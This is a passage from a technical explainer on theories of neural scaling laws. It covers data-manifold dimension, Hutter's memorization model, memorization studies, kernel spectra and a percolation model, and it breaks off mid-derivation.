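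This also shows why the method gets worse as the dimension rises. The median ratio is 1.013 at $d = 53$ and 1.008 at $d = 90$, so small departures from even spacing can change the estimate considerably. When Sharma and Kaplan tested the method on artificial data of known dimension, it was fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually gave values that were too low above that.

### Tests with known and unknown dimensions

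In Sharma and Kaplan's main experiment, a randomly initialized teacher network computed a function of between 2 and 19 inputs, and student networks of various sizes trained on an unlimited supply of its outputs. *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2022), the journal version of the paper, reports fitted lines for the measured dimension in terms of the exponent $\alpha_N$. The fits were about $4.1/\alpha_N$ for cross-entropy loss and $3.9/\alpha_N + 0.7$ for squared error, while the theory predicts $4/\alpha_N$. For a teacher with 19 inputs, $4/\alpha_N$ was 13.3 and the measured dimension was 13.7. The clearest exception was the teacher with two inputs and cross-entropy loss, for which $4/\alpha_N$ was 3.9 and the measured dimension was 1.9.

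The measured dimension was usually lower than the number of inputs, and the theory fit better with the measured dimension than with the number of inputs. Sharma and Kaplan thought that random teachers might not make full use of their inputs. When they kept only the most strongly curved of 5,000 random teachers, the gap shrank.

Like the parity experiment for the quanta model, these tests satisfy the main assumption by construction, because the teacher is a fairly smooth function of evenly spread inputs. They show that training can find the efficient fit that the derivation assumes. Real data may not satisfy the assumption, so Sharma and Kaplan also trained small image classifiers.

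| Dataset | Images | Dimension implied by the exponent ($4/\alpha_N$) | Measured dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs | 17.8 | 17.0 |
| SVHN | house numbers | 10.7 | 11.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | clothing | 10.7 | 9.9 |
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 6.0 | 9.4 |

Three of the four agree well, and on MNIST the loss fell faster than the minimum rate, which the theory allows. But the CIFAR-10 networks had only about 5,400 to 70,000 parameters, a range of little more than a factor of ten, and the power laws on the other three datasets were less clear. Fitting the training loss on CIFAR-10 instead of the test loss changes the implied dimension from 17.8 to 14.2.

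Other researchers, using stronger networks on CIFAR-10, had found an exponent of about 0.5 for the error rate and a dimension of about 8. That also agrees with the rule, but it means the same photographs can have a dimension of 17 in one network and 8 in another. So the "dimension of the data" is partly a property of the network, and a better architecture may be one that represents the data in fewer dimensions.

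### From parameters to training examples

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer, Sharma, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to the size of the dataset. It distinguishes two regimes, depending on what limits the network.

In the variance-limited regime, a network has nearly reached the best loss that its fixed resource, either parameters or data, allows. If a small network has far more training examples than parameters, the gap between its loss and the loss it would reach with infinite data falls as $1/D$, because its training gradient is an average over $D$ examples and the variance of an average falls as $1/D$. If a very wide network is trained on a small fixed dataset, the gap between its loss and the loss it would reach at infinite width falls in inverse proportion to the width. In both cases the exponent is 1 regardless of the data, and Bahri and colleagues found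 values close to 1 across several architectures and image datasets. Counting words into a fixed table gives the same exponent for the same reason.

In the resolution-limited regime, either dataset size or parameter count is practically unlimited, and the other determines how finely the network can resolve the data manifold. When dataset size $D$ is the limit, the loss depends on the distance from a new example to the nearest training example, which shrinks as $D^{-1/d}$ on a manifold of dimension $d$. If the network matches the true function at every training point and both are smooth, they can't differ much over such a short distance. Bahri and colleagues proved that the loss then falls at least as fast as $D^{-1/d}$. For a network that interpolates with accurate straight pieces, they expect an exponent of $4/d$, the same as for parameters. In models with fixed features, they also used the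 kernel spectrum to derive that the two exponents are equal.

This differs from the quanta model, in which the data exponent is always smaller than the parameter exponent. In tests using teachers with 2 to 9 inputs, the data exponents closely matched $4/d$. The researchers judged the relationship less clear on standard image datasets.

Bahri and colleagues also checked whether the exponent depends on the inputs or on the labels. They merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, into fewer, broader categories and trained the same kind of network on datasets of different sizes. The number of categories changed the loss but had no visible effect on the data exponent. However, adding random noise to images from CIFAR-10 changed the exponent strongly. They concluded that the networks may mostly be learning the structure of the images, largely independently of the classification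 task.

This result fits the manifold account, because merging labels doesn't change the images. It is harder to reconcile with Sharma and Kaplan's definition of the manifold, under which a coarser task could need fewer dimensions. It also doesn't rule out quanta. A network may still have to recognize dolphins and whales to label a photograph "sea mammals", so the skills it needs and their frequencies may hardly change.

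### The test on GPT-2

For language, Kaplan's parameter exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53 under the $4/d$ rule. Sharma and Kaplan measured the dimension in the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model, which has 117 million parameters, using the activations at the last token of each of 10,000 texts. They estimated a dimension of about 140 for the final layer and cautiously concluded that $d$ is above 90.

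This agrees with the theory only in that the exponent is above the minimum. At $d = 90$ the minimum is 0.044, and halving the loss at that exponent would take about 5.9 million times as many parameters, compared with about 9,100 times as many at Kaplan's exponent. The real gap may be wider, because the method tends to underestimate large dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan wrote that it would have been more exciting to find that the exponent equaled the minimum. They suggested that the mismatch might come from the transformer's architecture, special structure in the data, a mixing of several manifolds in the activations, or an oversimplified theory.

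The activations of the first attention layer did match, with a dimension of 50 to 80, but Sharma and Kaplan declined to use this number. Scaling depends on the information needed to predict the next token, and they noted that the early layers may not isolate it. They also measured the dimension within a single passage of 1,024 tokens and found about 7. The activations look low-dimensional within one text and very high-dimensional across many texts, so a single number may not describe them.

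### A theory for transformers

Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, proved a version of the result for transformers and reported a much better fit for language. They assume that the inputs lie on a $d$-dimensional surface and, for their predictions about language models, that the target function satisfies only the Lipschitz condition. This gives

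$$\alpha_N = \frac{2}{d}, \qquad \alpha_D = \frac{2}{2+d}$$

The formula for parameters is the one for constant cells. The data exponent has an extra 2 in its denominator because many cells must be estimated from limited data. With $N$ constant cells, the approximation error is $N^{-2/d}$, but each cell has only about $D/N$ examples, which adds an error of roughly $N/D$. The total is lowest when the two errors are about equal, at $N = D^{d/(d+2)}$, where the error is $D^{-2/(d+2)}$.

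Eliminating $d$ gives $\alpha_D = \alpha_N/(\alpha_N+1)$, the same relation as in the quanta model, so the two accounts can predict the same pair of exponents for different reasons. For Chinchilla's parameter exponent of 0.34, the relation gives a data exponent of 0.25, compared with the fitted value of 0.28.

To test the data exponent, Havrilla and Liao trained transformers with 125 million parameters on web pages (OpenWebText), database code (the SQL part of The Stack) and simple stories generated by a language model (TinyStories). They varied the size of each dataset over three orders of magnitude. To estimate the dimension, they took the final-layer activations of 32 random tokens from each document, shuffled them together and compared the distances to the 20 nearest neighbours.

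The observed data exponents were all between 0.10 and 0.15, and each prediction was within 0.02 of the observed value. TinyStories had the lowest estimated dimension and the largest exponent, as the theory predicts.

The fit is less impressive than it first appears. Predicting an exponent of 0.125 for every dataset would have missed by at most 0.025. Havrilla and Liao's estimates of $d$ also ranged from about 13 to 20 across the three model and text settings they varied, which corresponds to predicted exponents from 0.133 down to 0.091. In addition, they fitted their lines to the raw test loss, while the theory describes the error above the floor. Subtracting a realistic floor would raise the observed exponents, perhaps by a factor of two, and could spoil the match.

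The predictions for model size were less accurate. Their estimated dimension of 15.6 for OpenWebText gives a parameter exponent of 0.13, well above Kaplan's 0.076. They suggest that the largest models may not have trained for long enough and that the unpredictability of text may flatten the curve, both of which would lower the observed exponent. They also expect better predictions from a better estimate of how smooth the target function is. That estimate can't come from the exponent itself, because a rougher function on a lower-dimensional surface can produce the same exponent as a smoother function on a higher-dimensional one.

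### How many dimensions does text have?

The estimated dimension $d$ of the data manifold depends on which scaling exponent we use and which rule we use to convert it to $d$. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) applies a $2/d$ rule and gets a dimension of 26.3 from Kaplan's exponent but about 5.7 from Chinchilla's. It attributes the difference to Kaplan's large models being under-trained.

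| Parameter exponent for language | $d$ under the $4/d$ rule | $d$ under the $2/d$ rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.076 (Kaplan and colleagues) | 53 | 26 |
| 0.34 (Chinchilla, as used by Havrilla and Liao) | 12 | 6 |

The direct measurements disagree by at least as much. Sharma and Kaplan's estimate for web text was above 90 and Havrilla and Liao's was about 16, even though both used final-layer activations from transformers of similar size. The two studies used different estimators and sampled tokens differently. Havrilla and Liao took many tokens from each document. If a point's nearest neighbours often come from its own document, their estimate may be closer to the low value that Sharma and Kaplan found within a single passage.

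Later work mostly adds to the doubts about the absolute numbers:

- *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports dimensions of 5 to 38 in models whose layers have 768 to 4,096 units, with a similar range whatever the model's size. Better-performing Llama models tended to have lower values, but the paper treats the dimension as only a weak proxy for how well a model generalizes.
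- *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) warns that estimates are sensitive to the choice of model that turns text into vectors.
- *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) measured variations on medical texts that language models had generated. When the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, rose from 0.6 to 1.4, estimates ranged from 4 to 32 for one model and from 10 to 21 for another.
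- *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) extends the theory to models that send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. It found stable estimates across layers but calls them a coarse proxy that depends on the representation. The smoothness it inferred from model size didn't quite agree with the smoothness it inferred from data.

All of these estimates are far below the number of units in a layer, so it seems fairly safe to say that text occupies relatively few dimensions inside a network. The manifold account also needs an accurate value of $d$, because an error of a factor of two in $d$ changes the predicted exponent by roughly a factor of two. For language, the uncertainty is currently larger than the differences the theory should explain.

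### Can discrete tokens lie on a smooth surface?

Unlike an image, a sentence can't change by a tiny amount. A vocabulary has nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog", and the set of all texts up to a given length is finite, so strictly speaking it has dimension 0. The proof by Havrilla and Liao doesn't avoid this problem, because its tokens carry the coordinates of a point on a smooth surface, whereas a language model's tokens are entries in a vocabulary.

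Defenders can reply that the relevant surface is inside the network. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers and combines these lists into activations that can take any value. Two contexts that call for similar predictions can have nearby activations even if they share no words, and the next-token probabilities vary continuously with the activations. The contexts form a finite set of points, but so does any sample from a surface, and we still assign that sample a dimension because the number of neighbours grows regularly with distance. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) explicitly makes a related assumption, that the dimension relevant to predicting the next token approaches a finite limit as the context gets longer.

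The derivation also doesn't need a surface that is smooth at every scale. If $d$ is near 53, even a 100,000-fold increase in parameters covers only a narrow range of cell widths, and the geometry only has to be regular within that range. Sharma and Kaplan also compare $4/\alpha_N$ to a fractal dimension, which measures how many pieces it takes to approximate an irregular shape to a given quality. Any task whose loss follows a power law has a dimension in this sense, even if its inputs are discrete. But this dimension is calculated from the exponent, so the theory explains the exponent only if a separate measurement gives the same number. For language, the separate measurements don't even agree with one another.

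A reasonable reply is that some of language is smooth enough for the argument. How formal or angry a passage sounds can vary by degrees, and a network that has learned how two passages continue can make a good guess about one in between. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays are much harder to fit into the argument. People with similar names don't have similar birthdays, so placing their names close together on a surface doesn't help a network guess one birthday from another. Narrower cells don't reduce the loss until each person has a separate cell, and after that the number of dimensions doesn't affect how quickly the loss falls.

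## How could memorizing Zipf-distributed data produce a power law?

If a learner memorizes arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, and never forgets them, its error rate depends only on the chance that the next person is new. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, built a model from this idea and called it plausibly the simplest one that gives power laws like those in deep learning. He called it totally unrealistic as a model of a neural network but believed it captured a true reason why loss falls with more data.

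### The chance of meeting something new

Hutter's learner keeps a table of every item it has seen and its correct answer. Any item missing from the table counts as one error.

Write $p_k$ for the frequency of the $k$-th most common item. The probability that $D$ random examples don't include item $k$ is $(1-p_k)^D$, and the probability that the next example is item $k$ is $p_k$. Multiplying these and adding up over all items gives the expected error:

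$$E(D) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p_k(1-p_k)^D \approx \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p_k\,e^{-Dp_k}$$

Items with frequency well above $1/D$ have almost certainly appeared already and add almost nothing to the sum, while items with frequency well below $1/D$ probably haven't, and each adds its whole frequency. The error is therefore roughly the total frequency of all items with frequency below $1/D$.

If $p_k$ is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the item with frequency $1/D$ has a rank proportional to $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$. The frequencies beyond rank $n$ add up to something proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, as in the quanta model, so

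$$E(D) \propto D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}, \qquad \alpha_D = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+1}$$

This is the same data exponent that Michaud and colleagues later derived for quanta.

For example, suppose the $k$-th item has a frequency of $1/(k(k+1))$. The most common item then makes up half of the data, the next a sixth and the next a twelfth. For large $k$ the frequencies fall as $k^{-2}$, so $\alpha = 1$ and the exponent is 1/2. Hutter's formula gives an error of about $0.886/\sqrt{D}$.

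| Examples seen | Different items seen | Chance that the next item is new |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 17 | 8.9% |
| 10,000 | about 176 | 0.89% |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,770 | 0.089% |

A hundred times more data removes nine tenths of the error. With a heavier tail, the error falls much more slowly. Hutter also considered $\alpha = 0.1$, for which the exponent is 0.091, close to Kaplan's 0.095 for language. In that case, a third of examples would still be new after a million had been seen, and about a tenth after a trillion.

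### How much depends on the tail

A memorizing learner doesn't always produce a power law. If there are only ten items, all equally common, the error is 0.5% after 50 examples and 0.003% after 100, so it falls exponentially. If each item is rarer than the one before it by a constant factor, the error falls as $1/D$, far steeper than the curves for language. In Hutter's model, exponents below 1 require a Zipf distribution.

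Noisy answers don't change the exponent. If the right answer for an item varies, the learner has to estimate it from several examples, and for squared error this adds a constant floor to the loss and a term that falls as $1/D$. The loss from items the learner has never seen still falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, which is slower than $1/D$, so with enough data it determines the slope of the loss above the floor.

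Hutter also tested a task in which the learner has to remember a label for each word, using real text: the first 20,469 words of a book. More than half of the different words occurred only once. The error followed a power law reasonably well for moderate amounts of data, then fell faster because the list of words was finite. Word frequencies are close to $1/k$, so $\alpha$ is about 0, where the formula gives an exponent of zero and breaks down.

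Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, worked out what happens at exactly that point. Their model predicts the next word from the current word alone, so it amounts to a table with one row for each word in the vocabulary. Every training step uses the whole dataset, so no word is ever unseen, and the only limit is the number of steps $S$. Gradient descent updates each row at a rate proportional to how often its word occurs. Kunstner and Bach assume that the next-word frequencies, once sorted, look the same for every row. The remaining squared error is then proportional to

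$$\sum_k p_k(1-\eta p_k)^{2S}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This is Hutter's sum with training steps in place of examples. For frequencies that fall as $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, it gives the same exponent, $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$.

At $\alpha = 0$ the frequencies have a finite sum only if the vocabulary is finite. For a vocabulary of $V$ words, the number of steps needed to reduce the excess loss to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its starting value grows as $V^{1-\varepsilon}$. With 50,000 words, and ignoring constant factors, halving the excess loss takes about 220 steps and reducing it to a tenth takes about 17,000. Reducing it to a quarter takes only about 15 times as many steps as halving it, so the loss curve bends downwards on log-log axes. With SignGD, the number of steps grows only as $\sqrt{V}$. Training runs on web text with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens came close to these predictions.

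So memorizing single words can't explain a power law that holds over many orders of magnitude. For memorization to produce Kaplan's data exponent, the frequencies of the memorized items would have to fall as about $k^{-1.1}$, where $k$ is an item's frequency rank. These items could be facts, phrases or combinations of words, but nobody can list them in advance and count them as we count words.

### Memory with limited room

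Hutter's table has unlimited room, so his model gives no exponent for parameters. Cabannes and colleagues filled this gap with an associative memory, which *A Tale of Tails* (2024) describes as a finite version of Hutter's learner. Each item and each answer has a vector of $w$ numbers. The memory stores all the pairs of items and answers by adding them together in a single $w \times w$ grid. To recall an answer, it combines the item's vector with the grid and picks the answer with the highest score. The pairs interfere with each other because they share the same cells, but a larger grid reduces the interference.

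In the notation used here, the test error is roughly

$$E \approx D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)} + w^{-c}$$

where $c$ depends on how strongly the learning algorithm favours common items over rare ones. The data term is the one Hutter found. With plenty of data, the error is a power law in the size of the memory.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a proof of the quanta view for associative memories. The same mathematics can also support the memorization account if we call the stored pairs memorized items instead of quanta.

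### One example or many

The quanta model and Hutter's model share an exponent because requiring $\tau$ examples instead of one only raises the minimum frequency at which an item is learned from $1/D$ to $\tau/D$. A learner that requires 100 examples needs about 100 times as much data to reach the same loss as one that requires a single example, but its loss curve has the same slope on a log-log plot.

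The threshold does affect how closely the order of learning follows frequency. The wait for an item's first appearance has a standard deviation about as large as the average wait, but for the hundredth appearance it is only a tenth of the average. Suppose one item is twice as common as another. If one example is enough to learn an item, the model learns the rarer one first a third of the time. If 100 examples are necessary, this almost never happens, so the learning order closely follows frequency, as the quanta model assumes.

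A threshold of one also gives a noisier curve. In a single run, Hutter's learner gets each new example either right or wrong, so its errors form a curve only when averaged over many runs or over time. Hutter showed that averaging over time smooths even a single run and gives the same exponent.

The larger difference is that a quantum can be a rule that covers cases the network has never seen, while an entry in Hutter's table covers only the example it stores. In the multitask parity experiment, every subtask had 100 random task bits, which allow about $10^{30}$ different inputs. A learner that had memorized a million of them would still have to guess on the next one, but a network that has learned to compute the parity of the right three bits answers all of them correctly.

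The learning curve may not follow a power law when a learner has to infer rules. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's model with data generated by a hidden hierarchy of rules. On the hierarchical data, the curve is S-shaped, and the number of examples at which the error drops grows exponentially with the depth of the hierarchy.

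Hutter's model could allow some generalization if each "item" were a group of similar inputs. His analysis would nearly apply if the groups were fixed before training and the learner treated all members of a group alike. He thought it more plausible that the grouping changes as data accumulate, which would also change the scaling.

### Why accurate learners may have to memorize

Hutter assumed that the learner memorizes. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that on long-tailed data a learner has to memorize to come close to the lowest possible error. He wanted to explain why networks typically fit 95–100% of their training labels, including wrong ones, even when they get only 50–80% right on test data. This behavior goes against the textbook advice that a good learner should ignore oddities.

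Feldman treats each class as a mixture of groups. Photographs of birds, for example, show many species from many angles against many backgrounds. If the frequencies of the groups have a long tail, many groups will appear exactly once in a dataset of $n$ examples. He assumes that the learner can't do well on a group until it has seen an example from that group.

Suppose a photograph is the only one of its kind in a dataset of $n$ examples. If its group makes up about $1/n$ of all data, fitting its label will help on future photographs from that group. If the group is far rarer, or the photograph is an outlier, fitting it has almost no benefit. With only one example, the learner can't tell which case applies, so it has to fit both kinds to benefit from the useful ones. It also has to fit a mislabelled example if that label is still its best guess. In a group with many members, the other examples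 reveal the error, and memorizing it can do harm.

He turned this into a lower bound. The expected error of any learner is at least the best achievable error plus

$$\tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of one-off training examples that it gets wrong})$$

where $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a group, given that exactly one example of it turned up. (This has nothing to do with the threshold $\tau$ above.) With 50,000 examples from 50,000 groups whose frequencies are proportional to $1/k$, about 17% of the examples are one-offs and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. A learner that fits none of them will have an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible, which is around 15% for ten equally common classes.

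Feldman's argument supports the memorization account by showing that one-off examples can matter a great deal, whatever the learner does with the rest, but it doesn't derive a power law. The result depends heavily on the assumption that examples from one group reveal nothing about another. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* reports a later information-theoretic proof that accurate learners must memorize one-off examples, but says it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

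### What image networks memorize

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this on image classifiers. They scored each training example by how much less likely a network is to label it correctly when it is left out of training. A score near 1 means the network can't infer the label from the rest of the data. Leaving out every image in turn would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000, so they instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 and MNIST. Each network trained on a random 70% of the images, which let them compare networks trained with and without a given image.

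On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by 2.6. Feldman and Zhang also found that 2.9% of ImageNet's test images, 8.9% of CIFAR-100's and 0.3% of MNIST's were strongly affected by at least one memorized training image. Most of these test images depended on a single training image, as the theory predicts.

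On CIFAR-100, they then removed the training images in these pairs and retrained. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and nearly all of the drop came from the affected test images, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. Some of this was an artefact of data collection, since the strongest effects almost always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker effects and mostly showed similar images from different sources.

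These experiments are good evidence that networks memorize rare examples and benefit from it, but much weaker evidence that memorization is the main source of accuracy. Removing the influential images lowered accuracy by 2.5 points out of 76, so most of what the network could do didn't depend on them. The memorized images also helped by resembling a test image, whereas Hutter's learner needs an exact repeat. Most of the memorization took place in the earlier layers, so the networks didn't work like a normal network with a lookup table attached at the end. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer, using features learned from the full dataset, just 38 images had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network.

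### Memorization in language models

Repeating this experiment with a large language model would mean training it thousands of times. Research on language models has also defined memorization in other ways. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) distinguishes memorizing labels from exact memorization in language models, where a model can reproduce its training text. Counting the passages a model can reproduce doesn't measure how much of the fall in loss comes from memorizing. A model may complete a passage by following a rule, as with a list of consecutive numbers, and may know a fact without being able to recite any sentence that contained it. The same paper argues that memorizing rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of them, so memorizing and generalizing aren't always alternatives.

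Michaud and colleagues provide a more indirect test, having measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of test text. If the models worked like Hutter's table, with the same loss on every unknown item, the losses would cluster around two values, one for known items and one for unknown items. They found no such split. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, but the rest were spread widely. Most of the mean loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 7 nats). A table with different losses for different items could produce this spread, so the result rules out only the simplest version of the model. It also counts against the simplest version of the quanta model, for the same reason.

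### Why random data repeat themselves, and what selection can do

Because many tokens already have losses near zero, a large model can learn little from most of the text it reads. In the example of Hutter's model with $\alpha = 1$, only about 1,600 of the 990,000 examples between the ten-thousandth and the millionth are new to the learner. The other 99.8% repeat something already in the table. Feldman and Zhang similarly suggest that removing random images did less damage than removing memorized ones because most random images are probably easy and add nothing.

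One remedy is to train only on the first occurrence of each item. About 176 examples then bring the error down to 0.89%, and about 1,770 bring it down to 0.089%. Ten times more training examples now remove nine tenths of the error, so the exponent has risen from 1/2 to 1. In general, dropping repeats changes the exponent from $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ to $\alpha$. This saves training time, but someone still has to collect and search the full million examples.

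The gain from selecting examples is smaller for a tail like that of language. At $\alpha = 0.1$, halving the error takes about 2,000 times more random examples or about 1,000 times more selected ones. No selection method can give a memorizing learner a better exponent than $\alpha$, because $n$ examples fill at most $n$ entries in the table, and the frequencies of the remaining items add up to at least a constant times $n^{-\alpha}$.

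The error can fall faster than any power law only if examples give information about other cases. Suppose a learner has to find an unknown cutoff between 0 and 1, and each example reveals whether one point lies above or below it. With $D$ random points, the error falls as $1/D$. If the learner always picks the midpoint of the remaining range, each answer halves that range, so the error falls exponentially. Twenty examples chosen this way do as well as about two million random ones.

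Neural networks can apparently benefit in a similar way. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, Sorscher and colleagues beat power-law scaling in 2022 by curating data, both in theory and in practice. If a network's error falls faster than any power law on well-chosen data, the network must be generalizing from at least some of its examples. A curve measured on random data may therefore reflect both how repetitive the data are and how hard the task is.

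Choosing the right examples is difficult because, as Feldman argued, a rare but useful example can look just like a mistake. In Feldman and Zhang's experiments, the images with the highest memorization scores were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabeled photographs, so a filter that keeps the examples a network predicts poorly will also keep errors.

Filtering the data or generating it with a model can also remove the rare items in the tail. *A Tale of Tails* adds a frequency cutoff to both Hutter's model and the associative memory to represent training on text generated by another model. The error then stops falling at some point, however much generated text is available. In the example with $\alpha = 1$, a generator that produced only the 100 most common items would leave the learner with an error of at least 1%.

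## Are the three explanations special cases of one model?

The quanta model and the memorizing learner lead to the same data exponent, and Havrilla and Liao's theory of smooth functions relates the data and parameter exponents in the same way as the quanta model. Matches like these suggest that the three explanations might be special cases of one model. Researchers have looked for such a model in kernel theory, which describes learners with fixed features, and in percolation theory, the physics of random clusters.

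### Learning components in order of strength

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. A neural network changes its features as it trains, while a fixed-feature learner uses the same features throughout training and learns only how much weight to give each one. Fixed-feature learners are much easier to analyse, and very wide networks trained in small steps behave almost like them.

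In the clock example, any target function on the loop of photographs, such as the height of the hand's tip, is a sum of waves, which are its components. One wave rises and falls once around the loop, another twice, and so on. If the learner's features change gradually from one photograph to the next, it represents slow waves strongly and fast ones weakly. The kernel spectrum is the list of these strengths, $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$.

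Bahri and colleagues worked out the average test loss when the target is a random mixture of the learner's features. It has the form

$$L(D) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i\,\bigl(1 - g_i(D)\bigr)$$

where $g_i(D)$, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of component $i$ that $D$ training examples pin down. If the strengths fall steeply, $D$ examples pin down the $D$ strongest components almost completely and the others hardly at all. The loss is then the total strength of every component after the $D$-th. When $\lambda_i$ is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha_K)}$, this total falls as $D^{-\alpha_K}$, by the same integral as in the quanta derivation. With strengths proportional to $i^{-1.5}$, learning 100 components leaves 7.7% of the loss and learning 400 leaves 3.8%, the same shares as for 100 and 400 quanta at $\alpha = 0.5$. Bahri and colleagues extended the result to shallower spectra with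 a method from statistical physics, following earlier work by Bordelon and colleagues.

The model also learns stronger components first, because each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in component $i$ by $1-\eta\lambda_i$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Kunstner and Bach's sum for single words is the case in which the strengths are word frequencies.

Limiting the number of features instead of the number of examples gives the same exponent. Bahri and colleagues found that exchanging random features for random training examples turns one loss into the other. They checked this with features from randomly initialized networks on handwritten digits shrunk to several sizes. The spectra were close to power laws, and the exponents for data and parameters were both close to $\alpha_K$.

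### Weyl's count of waves

In 1912 the mathematician Hermann Weyl counted the standing waves that fit into a region of space. The number with frequency up to $m$ grows as $m^d$, where $d$ is the dimension of the region. As the cells in the manifold account get narrower, their number grows in the same way.

This count connects the spectrum to the data manifold. A kernel measures how similar two inputs look through the learner's features. If it is smooth enough to have $t$ continuous derivatives, the strength of a wave with frequency $m$ can't exceed a constant times $m^{-(d+t)}$. A wave of frequency $m$ is roughly number $i = m^d$ on the list, so

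$$\lambda_i \lesssim i^{-(1+t/d)}$$

Bahri and colleagues expect a generic kernel to come close to this limit, which gives $\alpha_K = t/d$. The $4/d$ rule is the case $t = 4$. Exponents are small on high-dimensional surfaces because each frequency band contains many waves to learn.

Hutter's memorizing learner also fits into this framework if it has one feature per item, equal to 1 when the input is that item and 0 otherwise. The strength of each component is then the frequency of its item, so Zipf-distributed items give a power-law spectrum with $\alpha_K = \alpha$, even without a smooth data surface.

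The data exponent is still Hutter's $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, because random examples repeat items and $D$ of them determine far fewer than $D$ components. On a smooth surface, each new example differs from all the others and carries some information about many waves, so $D$ examples determine about $D$ components and the exponent is $\alpha_K$. The two accounts give different data exponents because they differ in how much new information each example carries.

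### What fixed features leave out

Kernel theory takes the spectrum as given. Bahri and colleagues note that realistic data enter their analysis only through the assumption of a power-law spectrum. A smooth surface and a Zipf distribution can both produce such a spectrum, so finding one in real data wouldn't show which account is right.

Language models also learn their features. In Bahri and colleagues' experiments, trained features scaled noticeably better than random ones, so the exponent depends on how training changes the features as well as on the data. We could measure the spectrum of a trained language model, but it would partly result from the learning that the theory is supposed to explain.

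The multitask parity problem shows how much feature learning can matter. A fixed-feature learner has to spread its strength over all 161,700 possible sets of three bits, because its features can't adapt to the set that matters for a given subtask. It therefore needs a number of examples of that order for every subtask. Training lets a network's features concentrate on the right three bits, so the kernel spectrum greatly overstates the difficulty of learning skills of this kind.

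### Data as a random lattice

Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, tries to derive the power law from the structure of the data. In Brill's model, every possible input is a point on a lattice, a grid with one axis for each way inputs can vary. A function represents the behaviour the network needs at each point. Two neighbouring points get a bond if either one's function would give the right answer at both.

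For example, two nearly identical requests to translate a sentence into French need the same function, so a bond connects them. Points connected by chains of bonds form a cluster, and a network can generalize within it. A request for Python code needs a different function and lies in a different cluster. If a point has no bonds, a network can only memorize its answer, and Brill treats such points as outside the data distribution.

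Brill also assumes that the input format is unrelated to the structure of the task, so the pattern of bonds looks random and percolation theory describes the clusters. In the simplest version, each point of the lattice belongs to the data with probability $p$, independently of the others. When $p$ is small, the data form many separate clusters. Above a critical threshold $p_c$, one cluster spans the whole lattice and contains most of the data.

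In high dimensions, the threshold is approximately $p_c = 1/(2d-1)$, or about 0.5% for 100 dimensions. A point on a $d$-dimensional lattice has $2d$ neighbours, so a chain that arrives from one of them has $2d-1$ possible next points. The chain can continue indefinitely only if, on average, at least one of these is in the data.

Clusters at the threshold are sparse and branch like trees. The number of points in a cluster grows as its radius to the power $D_f$, the fractal dimension. A cluster whose branches are typically $l$ steps long has about $l^2$ points. In a space with many dimensions, each branch wanders like a random walk, so $l$ steps take it only about $\sqrt{l}$ from its start. The number of points therefore grows as the fourth power of the radius, and $D_f = 4$.

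When $p$ is at or below the threshold, Brill identifies the clusters with quanta because each has its own function to learn. Above the threshold, the single dominant cluster corresponds to the data manifold. Its dimension is 4 just above the threshold and rises to the full lattice's dimension as $p$ increases.

### Clusters compete for parameters

Suppose the clusters follow a Zipf distribution, so that the $k$-th largest contributes a loss proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ before the network learns anything about it. The network has $N$ degrees of freedom, which are independent adjustable quantities, and spends $n_k$ of them on cluster $k$. The function on each cluster is smooth, so the loss there falls as in the manifold account:

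$$L = \sum_k k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,n_k^{-c/D_f}$$

Here $c$ is 2 if the learner approximates functions with constant pieces and 4 if it uses linear pieces, as a ReLU network does. A cluster that gets no degrees of freedom keeps its full loss.

The best allocation puts each extra degree of freedom where it lowers the loss most. At the optimum, every cluster that receives any must offer the same gain from one more. Setting the derivatives equal gives

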